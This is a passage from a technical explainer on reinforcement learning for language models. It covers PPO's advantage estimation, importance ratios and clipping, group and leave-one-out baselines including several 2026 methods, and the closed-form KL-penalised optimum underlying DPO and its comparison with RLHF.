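A low λ reduces the variance that randomly sampling later tokens adds to an earlier token's advantage estimate. Suppose the critic correctly estimates that the first token raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6, and the final reward is always 1 or 0. At λ=1, the first token's advantage estimate is 0.5 in 60% of samples and −0.5 in the other 40%, so its mean is the correct 0.1 but its standard deviation is 0.49. At λ=0, the estimate is 0.1 in every sample.

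The effect of a given λ depends on response length. The final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is λ raised to the number of tokens that follow. With λ at 0.95 and a 50-token summary, that weight is about 8%, and the critic's predictions make up the other 92%. Even a λ close to 1 can therefore leave the advantages of early tokens almost entirely dependent on the critic.

Even a critic that is wrong by the same amount everywhere can cause bias. If all its predictions are one point too low, the errors cancel in every $\delta_t$ except the last, where no later prediction offsets the error. At λ=0, the token that ends the response then gets an advantage one point too high, while tokens that continue the response get the correct advantage, so the policy learns to stop early. At λ=1, the same error raises every advantage equally and adds only noise.

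Schulman and colleagues considered bias the more serious problem, because an algorithm with a biased gradient can converge to a solution that is not even a local optimum, no matter how many samples it uses. They still found intermediate values of λ useful in their robot tasks. Those tasks started from untrained policies, whereas RLHF starts from a capable language model, so the best λ may differ.

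### Reusing a batch

When PPO reuses a batch, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each response by how much more or less likely it has become:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\,f(y)\right]$$

The identity is exact, but the weight is a product of one ratio per token, so its variance grows quickly with response length. Each token's ratio averages 1 under the old policy. If it has variance $v$ at every position, the whole-response ratio for $T$ tokens has variance $(1+v)^T-1$. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, the whole-response ratio has a standard deviation of 0.37 for 50 tokens and 3.3 for 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, most responses get weights well below 1 and a few get very large ones. A common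 rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the batch size by one plus the variance of the weights. By this rule, 512 such responses give an estimate about as precise as 42 responses sampled from the current policy.

PPO therefore weights each token's term by that token's own ratio, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})$. These ratios stay close to 1, but they don't correct for changes in the probability of the surrounding text. If each of 50 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the whole response becomes 2.7 times as likely, but PPO still gives each token a weight of 1.02.

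The advantages also go out of date. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes PPO as estimating them once per batch, then running an inner loop of updates to the policy and the critic. By the last pass, PPO is updating the policy with advantages estimated for an earlier version of it. Making only one update per batch removes both errors but requires more sampling.

### What clipping discards

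Clipping keeps the policy close enough to $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for these approximations to hold. For each token, PPO maximises

$$\min\Big(\rho_t\,\hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big)$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval by the nearer endpoint. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a token contributes a gradient in the following cases:

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
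| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | yes | yes | no |
| Negative | no | yes | yes |

PPO removes a token's gradient only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. If other updates have moved it the wrong way, the token keeps its gradient and its probability can recover. This asymmetry arises because PPO takes the minimum of a clipped and an unclipped term for each token. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, explains that the minimum makes PPO's objective a lower bound on the unclipped one. Maximising the unclipped objective with no other limit would lead to excessively large updates.

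Earlier algorithms, such as trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), explicitly limited how far the policy could move. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation of that limit that avoids TRPO's heavy second-order computation. The approximation is loose because a clipped token's probability can still change. The token stops contributing to the gradient, but it shares parameters with other tokens, so their updates affect it. In the example of 50 tokens that each become 2% more likely, every ratio stays well within the clipping range, so clipping has no effect.

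Discarding these gradients biases the update, especially against rare tokens. A token's probability can rise only from 0.001 to 0.0012 before its gradient is discarded, however large its advantage. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its upper limit, which would be 1.08. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average in their RLHF runs, so the bias was probably small there. It would be larger with more passes per batch or a higher learning rate.

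### Differences between sampling and training software

Since 2025, researchers have paid attention to another mismatch, which exists even on the first pass. Large training runs usually generate responses with one program, built for fast sampling, and compute gradients with another. The two programs can round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so the same parameters give slightly different token probabilities. The responses then come from a slightly different distribution than the one in the formula, which biases the gradient.

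Small differences between the two programs' probabilities build up over long responses, as importance ratios do. If the ratio between these probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.01 per token, the whole-response ratio has a standard deviation of 0.07 for 50 tokens and 1.1 for 8,192 tokens. The problem is therefore likely to matter more for long reasoning than for short summaries.

Li and colleagues tested two 2025 corrections. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each term by the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, up to a cap. Masked importance sampling drops terms whose ratio is too far from 1. Both made GRPO more stable on maths problems that the model answered in one turn, but both had trouble when the model could also write and run Python code over several turns. Li and colleagues' own method, which uses a different baseline and doesn't correct for the mismatch, stayed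 stable in both settings and kept the two programs' distributions close.

They conclude that variance, and not only mismatch, causes the instability. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show how much each contributes, because the new baseline reduced both. Noisy updates may push the policy into regions where the two programs disagree more, and the disagreement then adds bias to the next update.

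### Advantage normalisation

Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \mathrm{mean}(\hat A)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat A)}$$

This keeps update sizes steady when the reward model's scale is unusual or the rewards drift during training. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the settings that earlier studies linked to PPO's instability.

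Dividing every advantage in the batch by the same standard deviation changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Late in training, near the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, all responses to a prompt get almost the same total reward, so the true advantages are small and the updates should shrink. Normalisation instead scales the remaining differences, including the critic's errors, back up to a standard deviation of 1, so the policy keeps moving around the optimum unless the learning rate falls.

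### Leave-one-out and group baselines

A critic costs memory and adds bias through GAE. The main alternative is to sample several responses to each prompt and compare them with one another. RLOO samples $K$ responses and uses this estimate:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

The policy samples the other responses independently, so using their mean reward as the baseline adds no bias. But this mean is noisy, with a variance equal to the reward variance for that prompt divided by $K-1$. With two responses, the baseline is as noisy as a single reward.

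Sampling more responses to each prompt gives a better baseline but leaves fewer distinct prompts in a batch of fixed size. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, isolated the effect of having fewer prompts by giving every prompt a fixed baseline from eight responses generated beforehand. With baseline quality held equal, eight responses to each prompt produced a higher gradient variance than one response to each of eight times as many prompts. The gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains than when they were all maths problems.

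GRPO's baseline is the mean reward of the whole group, including the response's own reward. For rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, RLOO's advantages are about 0.27, 0.13, −0.13 and −0.27, while subtracting the group mean gives 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. These are three quarters of the RLOO values, and for a group of $K$ responses the factor is $(K-1)/K$. If all groups have the same size, this bias has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate.

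GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

This bias is more serious because each prompt has its own divisor, so the division changes how much the prompts count relative to one another. The earlier policy gives response A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, for rewards of 11 and 10. With groups of two, GRPO's average gradient is 0.09, which happens to equal the true gradient. If B's reward is 10.99 instead, the true gradient falls to 0.0009, but GRPO's average stays at 0.09. A prompt whose responses differ in reward by 0.01 therefore gets as large an update as one whose responses differ by 1. If the reward model's small differences are mostly error, GRPO amplifies that error.

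When rewards are 0 or 1 and groups are large, GRPO divides each prompt's gradient by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy answers the prompt correctly. GRPO then maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$. A prompt that the policy answers correctly 99% of the time gets five times the weight of one it answers correctly 50% of the time.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward, because GRPO usually adds the penalty as a separate loss, which it does not divide. For a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the trade-off between reward and distance is roughly what a tenth of the stated $\beta$ would give without the division. This is another reason why GRPO and DPO runs with equal $\beta$ have different objectives.

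### Pairwise gradients

P3O, the method that Wu and colleagues proposed in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, samples two responses to each prompt and weights the update by the difference in their rewards. While the policy is still the one that wrote the responses, the gradient estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}$$

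On a fresh batch, P3O's gradient estimate is the same as RLOO's with $K=2$. When P3O reuses a batch, it multiplies this estimate by the whole-response ratios of both responses and clips at the level of responses. This avoids the bias of per-token ratios, but whole-response ratios have much higher variance.

Wu and colleagues motivate P3O by noting that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. They prove that P3O and DPO each make the same updates under two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt. PPO does not, if its critic starts from the same parameters in both cases, because the critic has to learn the constant for each prompt. PPO's result can therefore depend on these constants, which carry no information.

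The P3O experiments trained models of 1 and 6 billion parameters to answer questions from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, and a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. On question answering, P3O reached higher rewards than PPO at each distance from the reference model, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time. P3O changes the baseline, the ratios and the clipping together, so we can't tell from this result which change helped. The PPO runs followed a public implementation, and some of the gap may come from that implementation's settings.

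### Baselines proposed in 2026

Several methods from 2026 are designed to estimate an accurate baseline with fewer responses per prompt and no full-size critic. They were tested mainly on maths, code and other tasks with automatically checked answers.

#### The optimal token baseline

Li and colleagues replace the group mean with a weighted mean, computed separately at each token position:

$$\hat B_t = \frac{\sum_i G_t^{(i)}\, W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}$$

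$G_t$ is the reward from position $t$ onwards, and $W_t$ is the sum of the squared sizes of the token scores up to that position. Noisier responses get more weight, as in the variance-minimising baseline for whole responses. The method uses the logit approximation for these sizes, so it doesn't need to compute extra gradients.

Training with groups of four reached results comparable to those with groups of 32, using 66% fewer tokens on single-turn maths problems and 68% fewer with the Python tool. In the main comparison, with groups of 16 and an 8-billion-parameter model, the peak score on the AIME 2025 maths competition was 30.3%, compared with 25.3% for GRPO. Peak scores do not show where a run ended, and some of the competing runs later collapsed.

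As in GRPO, the baseline includes the response's own reward, but here the resulting bias does more than change the learning rate, because a response with a larger weight contributes more to its own baseline and its advantage shrinks more. Li and colleagues treat this bias as negligible because it is inversely proportional to the group size, but in a group of four, each response contributes a quarter of its own baseline on average.

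#### Value models as priors

*V0.5*, by Zhang and colleagues, starts from a prediction $V$ by a frozen value model. That model estimates how often a policy will succeed on a new prompt from a list of its recent successes and failures. The method then combines $V$ with the mean reward $\bar v$ of a few fresh responses:

$$b = w\,\bar v + (1-w)\,V, \qquad w = \frac{\hat\Delta^2}{\hat\Delta^2 + 1/k}, \qquad \hat\Delta^2 = \max\Big(0,\;(\bar v - V)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)$$

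Rewards are −1 or 1, so the mean reward of $k$ responses has a variance of at most $1/k$. Suppose three of four responses are correct, so the mean reward $\bar v$ is 0.5. If the value model predicted 0.2, the gap could easily be chance, so $w$ is zero and the baseline stays at 0.2. If it predicted −0.6, the gap is too large to put down to chance, so $w$ is 0.79 and the baseline moves to 0.27.

If the method used only the frozen model's prediction, a wrong prediction would add variance but no bias, because the model makes it before the responses exist. The bias comes from $\bar v$ and $w$, which both depend on the response's own reward. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this formula with four or eight responses per prompt outperformed GRPO with 16, but training failed to converge with one or two. The full method, which samples more responses when the prediction looks wrong, gained over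 10% on some maths benchmarks. The listed settings include a small KL penalty for GRPO and none for *V0.5*, so the baseline was not the only difference. Training the value model also took about 40 hours on 128 GPUs, which the comparison of training steps does not include.

#### Baselines from the model's internal states

POISE, a method from Choi and colleagues, predicts the expected reward with a linear regression. The regression's inputs are the policy's hidden states (the numbers its layers compute while processing text) and its uncertainty about each token. The policy has already computed these, so the regression adds almost no computation.

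Predicting a response's baseline from its own hidden states is risky because they contain a lot of information about whether the response will succeed. If the regression predicted each response's reward perfectly, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. POISE therefore samples two responses and predicts the baseline for each from the hidden states of the other.

An experiment on maths problems with a 4-billion-parameter model shows how much this matters. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks:

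| Training | Responses per prompt | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 25.8 |
| Baseline from the response's own states | 1 | 40.7 |
| Baseline from the prompt's states only | 1 | 47.5 |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1 |

Giving the regression extra information from the response being scored lowered the score by 6.8 points, which is direct evidence that a biased baseline can do harm. The lead over PPO is much smaller, and different PPO settings might remove it.

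In the main experiments, on tasks from six domains, POISE beat DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, by 1.35 points with one model and 1.96 with another. DAPO used eight responses per prompt. POISE also beat RLOO with two responses per prompt, by 1.68 and 1.60 points. RLOO used the same number of prompts and responses as POISE, so this comparison better measures what the predicted baseline adds.

#### Sharing one response per prompt across the batch

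*BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) samples one response to each prompt and builds its baseline from the rewards on the other prompts. Before training, it samples responses from the reference model to estimate the probability of success on each prompt. During training, it scales these estimates up or down according to how the rest of the batch performs. If the estimate for a prompt is 0.3 and the other prompts do 20% better than their estimates, the baseline is 0.36.

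This baseline estimated the expected reward with a mean squared error 69% lower than that of REINFORCE++, which uses one average for the whole batch. The error was also lower than that of a group mean over eight responses. Gong and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with three update rules. GRPO uses one importance ratio per token, GSPO uses one per response, and GPG uses none. Every step used 512 responses, and the table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

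| Update rule | 8 responses, group mean, 300 steps | 1 response, REINFORCE++ baseline, 300 steps | 1 response, BASIS, 150 steps | 1 response, no baseline, 300 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 43.1% | 47.3% | 19.2% |
| GPG | 49.2% | 46.3% | 48.3% | 22.7% |
| GSPO | 50.2% | 49.5% | 48.1% | 45.8% |

With GRPO's rule, BASIS matched the eight-response version in 8.3 hours of online training instead of 15.5, not counting the time spent sampling responses beforehand. With GSPO's rule, it finished 2.1 points below the eight-response version and below the cruder REINFORCE++ baseline, though both had twice as many steps. A more accurate baseline did not always produce a better policy under these budgets.

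The last column also shows that, without a baseline, replacing GRPO's per-token ratios with one ratio per response raised accuracy from 19.2% to 45.8%. How much a baseline helps therefore depends on the rest of the algorithm, and a gain measured with one update rule may not appear with another.

BASIS has a small bias of its own, because it tunes the initial estimates on the same batch it uses for the update. Gong and colleagues describe a variant that tunes them on the previous batch, which restores the independence their proof requires. In their one RLHF experiment, on the helpful-and-harmless dataset, BASIS reached higher training rewards than REINFORCE and REINFORCE++ late in training. This shows better optimisation against the reward model, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the answers.

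## What exact optimisation would give, and the offline losses derived from it

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so we can define how far a trained policy falls short of it. DPO starts from the same solution and replaces the policy gradient with a loss on a fixed set of comparisons.

### The closed-form optimum

Take a single prompt, and suppose that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum by moving the reward inside the logarithm of the penalty:

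$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values for all the responses do not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, fixes this:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

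With this distribution in the denominator, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, its value is $\beta\log Z(x)$, and any other policy falls short by

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

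This difference is the optimisation gap. For a whole dataset, it is the average over prompts.

Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying each reference probability by $e^r$ gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79. Dividing by this sum gives the optimal probabilities, about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The value of the objective at this optimum is log 2.79, or 1.03.

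| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective | Optimisation gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Partly trained (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Optimum (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Always the third response | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The last policy earns the most reward but has the largest gap, because the penalty outweighs the extra reward. A higher reward alone therefore does not show that one run optimised the objective better than another.

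The optimum changes quickly with β. At β=1, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7. At β=0.05, a common setting in PPO runs, it multiplies them by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. With β this small, the optimum in the example would give the third response almost all of the probability, and the reference model's gap would grow from 0.33 to 1.22. A PPO run at such a setting can raise the reward a lot and still end far from the optimum.

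### Why nobody can compute the normaliser

For real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over far too many responses to compute. It is also the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, so we could try to estimate it by sampling, but a few rare responses can dominate this average. Suppose β is 0.05 and all responses score the same except one in a million, which scores one point higher. That response contributes about 485 times as much to $Z(x)$ as the rest put together, but a sample of 1,000 responses has a 99.9% chance of missing it.

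The optimisation gap of a real language model is therefore unknown. Researchers can still compare the gaps of two policies trained on the same objective, because they can estimate $J$ for each from samples and the unknown $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in the difference.

### From the optimum to DPO

DPO avoids the normaliser by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

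$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, and the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the two policies. DPO puts the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, which gives every response an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The DPO loss is the reward model's training loss with this implicit reward in place of the score:

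$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In the three-response example, the optimum has implicit rewards of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the true rewards minus 1.03, so they predict the same preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any reward function, there is a policy whose implicit rewards match it up to a constant for each prompt, provided that the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

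The gradient of the loss shows what each comparison does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

Each update pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is two points higher than the rejected one's, and 0.88 when it is two points lower. The gradient still varies between batches because each contains only some of the pairs, but it has no noise from sampling responses.

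### The DPO paper's account of PPO's instability

Rafailov and colleagues also use the normaliser to explain why actor-critic methods such as PPO can be unstable. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ is the same as maximising the usual objective with $r - \beta\log Z(x)$ as the reward. The subtracted term acts as a baseline, and without it the policy gradient could have high variance. A critic can learn such a term, though this can be difficult. Some earlier work instead subtracted the reward of a human-written response, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as essentially a single-sample estimate of the normaliser. DPO's implicit reward already includes the normaliser, so DPO needs no baseline.

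The argument comes from the formula alone, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is not always a good baseline. In the three-response example with β at 0.05, it equals 1.92, while the reference model's average reward is 0.70. At the start of training, 80% of sampled responses would score at least 0.9 points below it. The argument is a good reason to use some baseline, but it does not establish how much noise remains when PPO uses a trained critic.

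### When the same objective gives the same policy

Even if DPO and PPO-based RLHF share an objective, their policies may differ for reasons other than the errors of PPO's optimiser. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that the policies have equal value under strong conditions. The proof assumes that preference data are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both methods optimise exactly, that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that the policy can represent the optimum.

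The last condition is doubtful for language models. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier proof that models which generate one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of the same form as $\pi^*$. When the policy cannot match the optimum, the policy that training produces depends on how the loss measures distance from the optimum.

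Policy gradient methods minimise the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, as the formula for the optimisation gap shows. Ji and colleagues prove that a generalised version of DPO minimises the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$. The reverse KL is large when the policy often gives responses that the optimal policy rarely gives. Minimising the forward KL spreads the policy's probability across the responses that the optimal policy often gives, because the forward KL is large when the policy rarely gives them.

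Suppose the optimum gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, but a limited model can learn only one of two policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concentrated | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| Spread out | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.60 |

Exact reinforcement learning would choose the concentrated policy, which mostly gives one of the two good responses. Minimising the forward KL would choose the other policy, which gives B half the time.

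The proof covers a loss that compares $K$ responses at once, using soft labels from a reward model, as $K$ goes to infinity. Ordinary DPO compares two responses and uses a single choice between them as the label, so it only approximately follows this pattern.

Ji and colleagues use the same analysis to propose EXO (efficient exact optimisation). EXO samples $K$ responses from the reference model and converts both the policy's implicit rewards and the reward model's scores into probabilities over those responses. It then minimises the reverse KL divergence between the two distributions. As $K$ grows, its gradient approaches the direction of the exact policy gradient, even for a limited policy. EXO in effect reweights the reference model's responses, so a few of them can have most of the weight once the policy has moved far from the reference model. They report good results with a finite $K$,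 but the guarantee holds only as $K$ goes to infinity.

### The choice of pairs also matters

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses the ordinary two-response loss. With unlimited data, DPO selects the implicit reward that the policy can express and whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often that pair appears in the data. These weights make no difference if the policy can express the true reward, but otherwise they can change the result completely.

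In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, the best, less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, and people usually prefer the first, so DPO raises θ. The table gives the resulting policies for β=1.

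| Policy | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs are 1 and 3 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Exact maximum of the RLHF objective | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO lowers the expected reward in the second row, although the labels contain no errors and the reference model often gives each of the three responses. RLHF avoids this only if its reward model learns the second response's reward from the small share of comparisons that include it. The example assumes enough data that even rare pairs appear many times. With a small dataset, the reward model could also be badly wrong about the second response.

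Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss to account for preferences that the policy cannot represent. They report that it predicts held-out human preferences better than DPO does.

### Limits of the reward model and of the policy

A reward model can also be too limited to represent the truth. Shi and colleagues work out what happens in each case, still assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation:

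| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| yes | no | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| no | yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| no | no | either can be better |

Their example for the second row amounts to the same one-parameter policy with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The first two responses are equally good, so the comparisons pull θ equally in both directions and DPO leaves the policy at the reference model, whatever β is. At β=0.1, the best policy of this kind gives the bad response less than 0.01% of the time, while DPO's policy gives it a third of the time.

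If the reward model has this limitation and the policy does not, the outcome reverses. The reward model learns the same score for all three responses, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO reaches the optimum.

In the last row, exact RLHF and exact DPO can perform differently only if the reward model and the policy differ in which rewards they can express. If both can express exactly the same rewards, the policy can represent the optimum for whatever reward model the first stage produces, so the direction of the KL divergence doesn't matter.

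Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which collects preferences on fresh responses from the current policy. When the reward model and policy have the same limits, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO. When only the policy is limited, online DPO can still do worse than RLHF. With suitably chosen response pairs, the online DPO loss approximates the RLHF objective, but the approximation can fail if the rewards are large or the policy's implicit reward fits them badly.

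Experiments tested these predictions on safety prompts with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using three seeds and an existing reward model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when the first half of the policy's layers was frozen, and worse when only the last block and output layer of the reward model were trained. RLHF's advantage also grew when the rewards were scaled up. The results agree with the theory, but the theory assumes perfect optimisers, and optimisation errors in these small-model runs could have contributed to the gaps.

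### Responses missing from the data

The DPO loss involves only the responses in the dataset, and many policies can fit those equally well. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) proves that every policy PPO can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be produced by PPO.

The first half of the proof follows from the closed-form optimum. If a reward model minimises the reward-model loss, the implicit reward of its optimal policy equals the reward model's score up to a constant for each prompt, so that policy also minimises the DPO loss.

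For the second half, they give an example with three responses and a single comparison, in which people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, even if most of the probability goes to $y_3$. PPO cannot give any probability to $y_3$, because the closed-form optimum multiplies each response's reference probability, which is zero for $y_3$.

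In this theorem, "PPO" means the policy that exactly maximises the objective for the trained reward model. A real PPO run has a noisy gradient and a biased critic, and it usually stops early, so its policy may not minimise the DPO loss. The theorem compares two sets of ideal solutions, so it cannot be used to predict which algorithm will do better in practice.

The example also relies on a reference probability of exactly zero, which Rafailov and colleagues' theorem rules out and a language model's softmax does not produce. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally. The single comparison does not constrain the reward of $y_3$, so a reward model can fit the data perfectly and still overrate it. At β=0.05, if $y_3$ scores just 0.42 points above $y_1$, exact PPO makes it nine times as probable as $y_1$. PPO is safer only if the reward model scores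 unseen responses sensibly or the KL penalty is strong enough to limit the damage.

Xu and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas PPO kept the probabilities of these responses low and learned the optimal policy. PPO samples its own responses during training, so the KL penalty also acts on responses outside the dataset. The toy problem illustrates the mechanism, but with only eight possible responses, PPO's sampling noise is far smaller than it would be for text.

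### Learning from limited preference data

With limited data, the two methods can differ even if both networks can represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues argue that DPO's policy is harder to learn than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token before writing the rest. In the optimal policy, a token's probability therefore depends on how the reference model would continue after it.

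Suppose responses have two tokens, β is 1, and the reward is 1 if the second token is correct and 0 otherwise. The reference model gets the second token right 90% of the time after the first token A, and 10% of the time after B. Although the reward depends only on the second token, the optimal policy raises the reference model's odds of A over B by a factor of $(0.9e+0.1)/(0.1e+0.9)$, or about 2.2.

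The same thing happens in their theorem about two-token responses. The part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only $k$ of $d$ features, but the optimal policy generally depends on all of them. With $n$ comparisons, the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order $d/n$ when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A reward model trained with a limit on the number of features has an error of order $k\log d/n$. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and a million comparisons, $d/n$ is 0.001 and $k\log d/n$ is about 0.00007, ignoring constant factors.

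Searching for the best small set of features is generally slow. For a faster estimator, Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The bound is 0.008 in this example, which does not establish an advantage over DPO, but the estimator may do better than its bound. In an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, their ordinary GPT-2 reward model needed less data than DPO's implicit reward.

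RLHF's policy must also learn the effect of early tokens, but it does so in the second stage, where it can sample as many responses as the compute budget allows without new human labels. RLHF can therefore need fewer comparisons than DPO, though this advantage depends on how well PPO optimises the policy.

### How DPO training falls short

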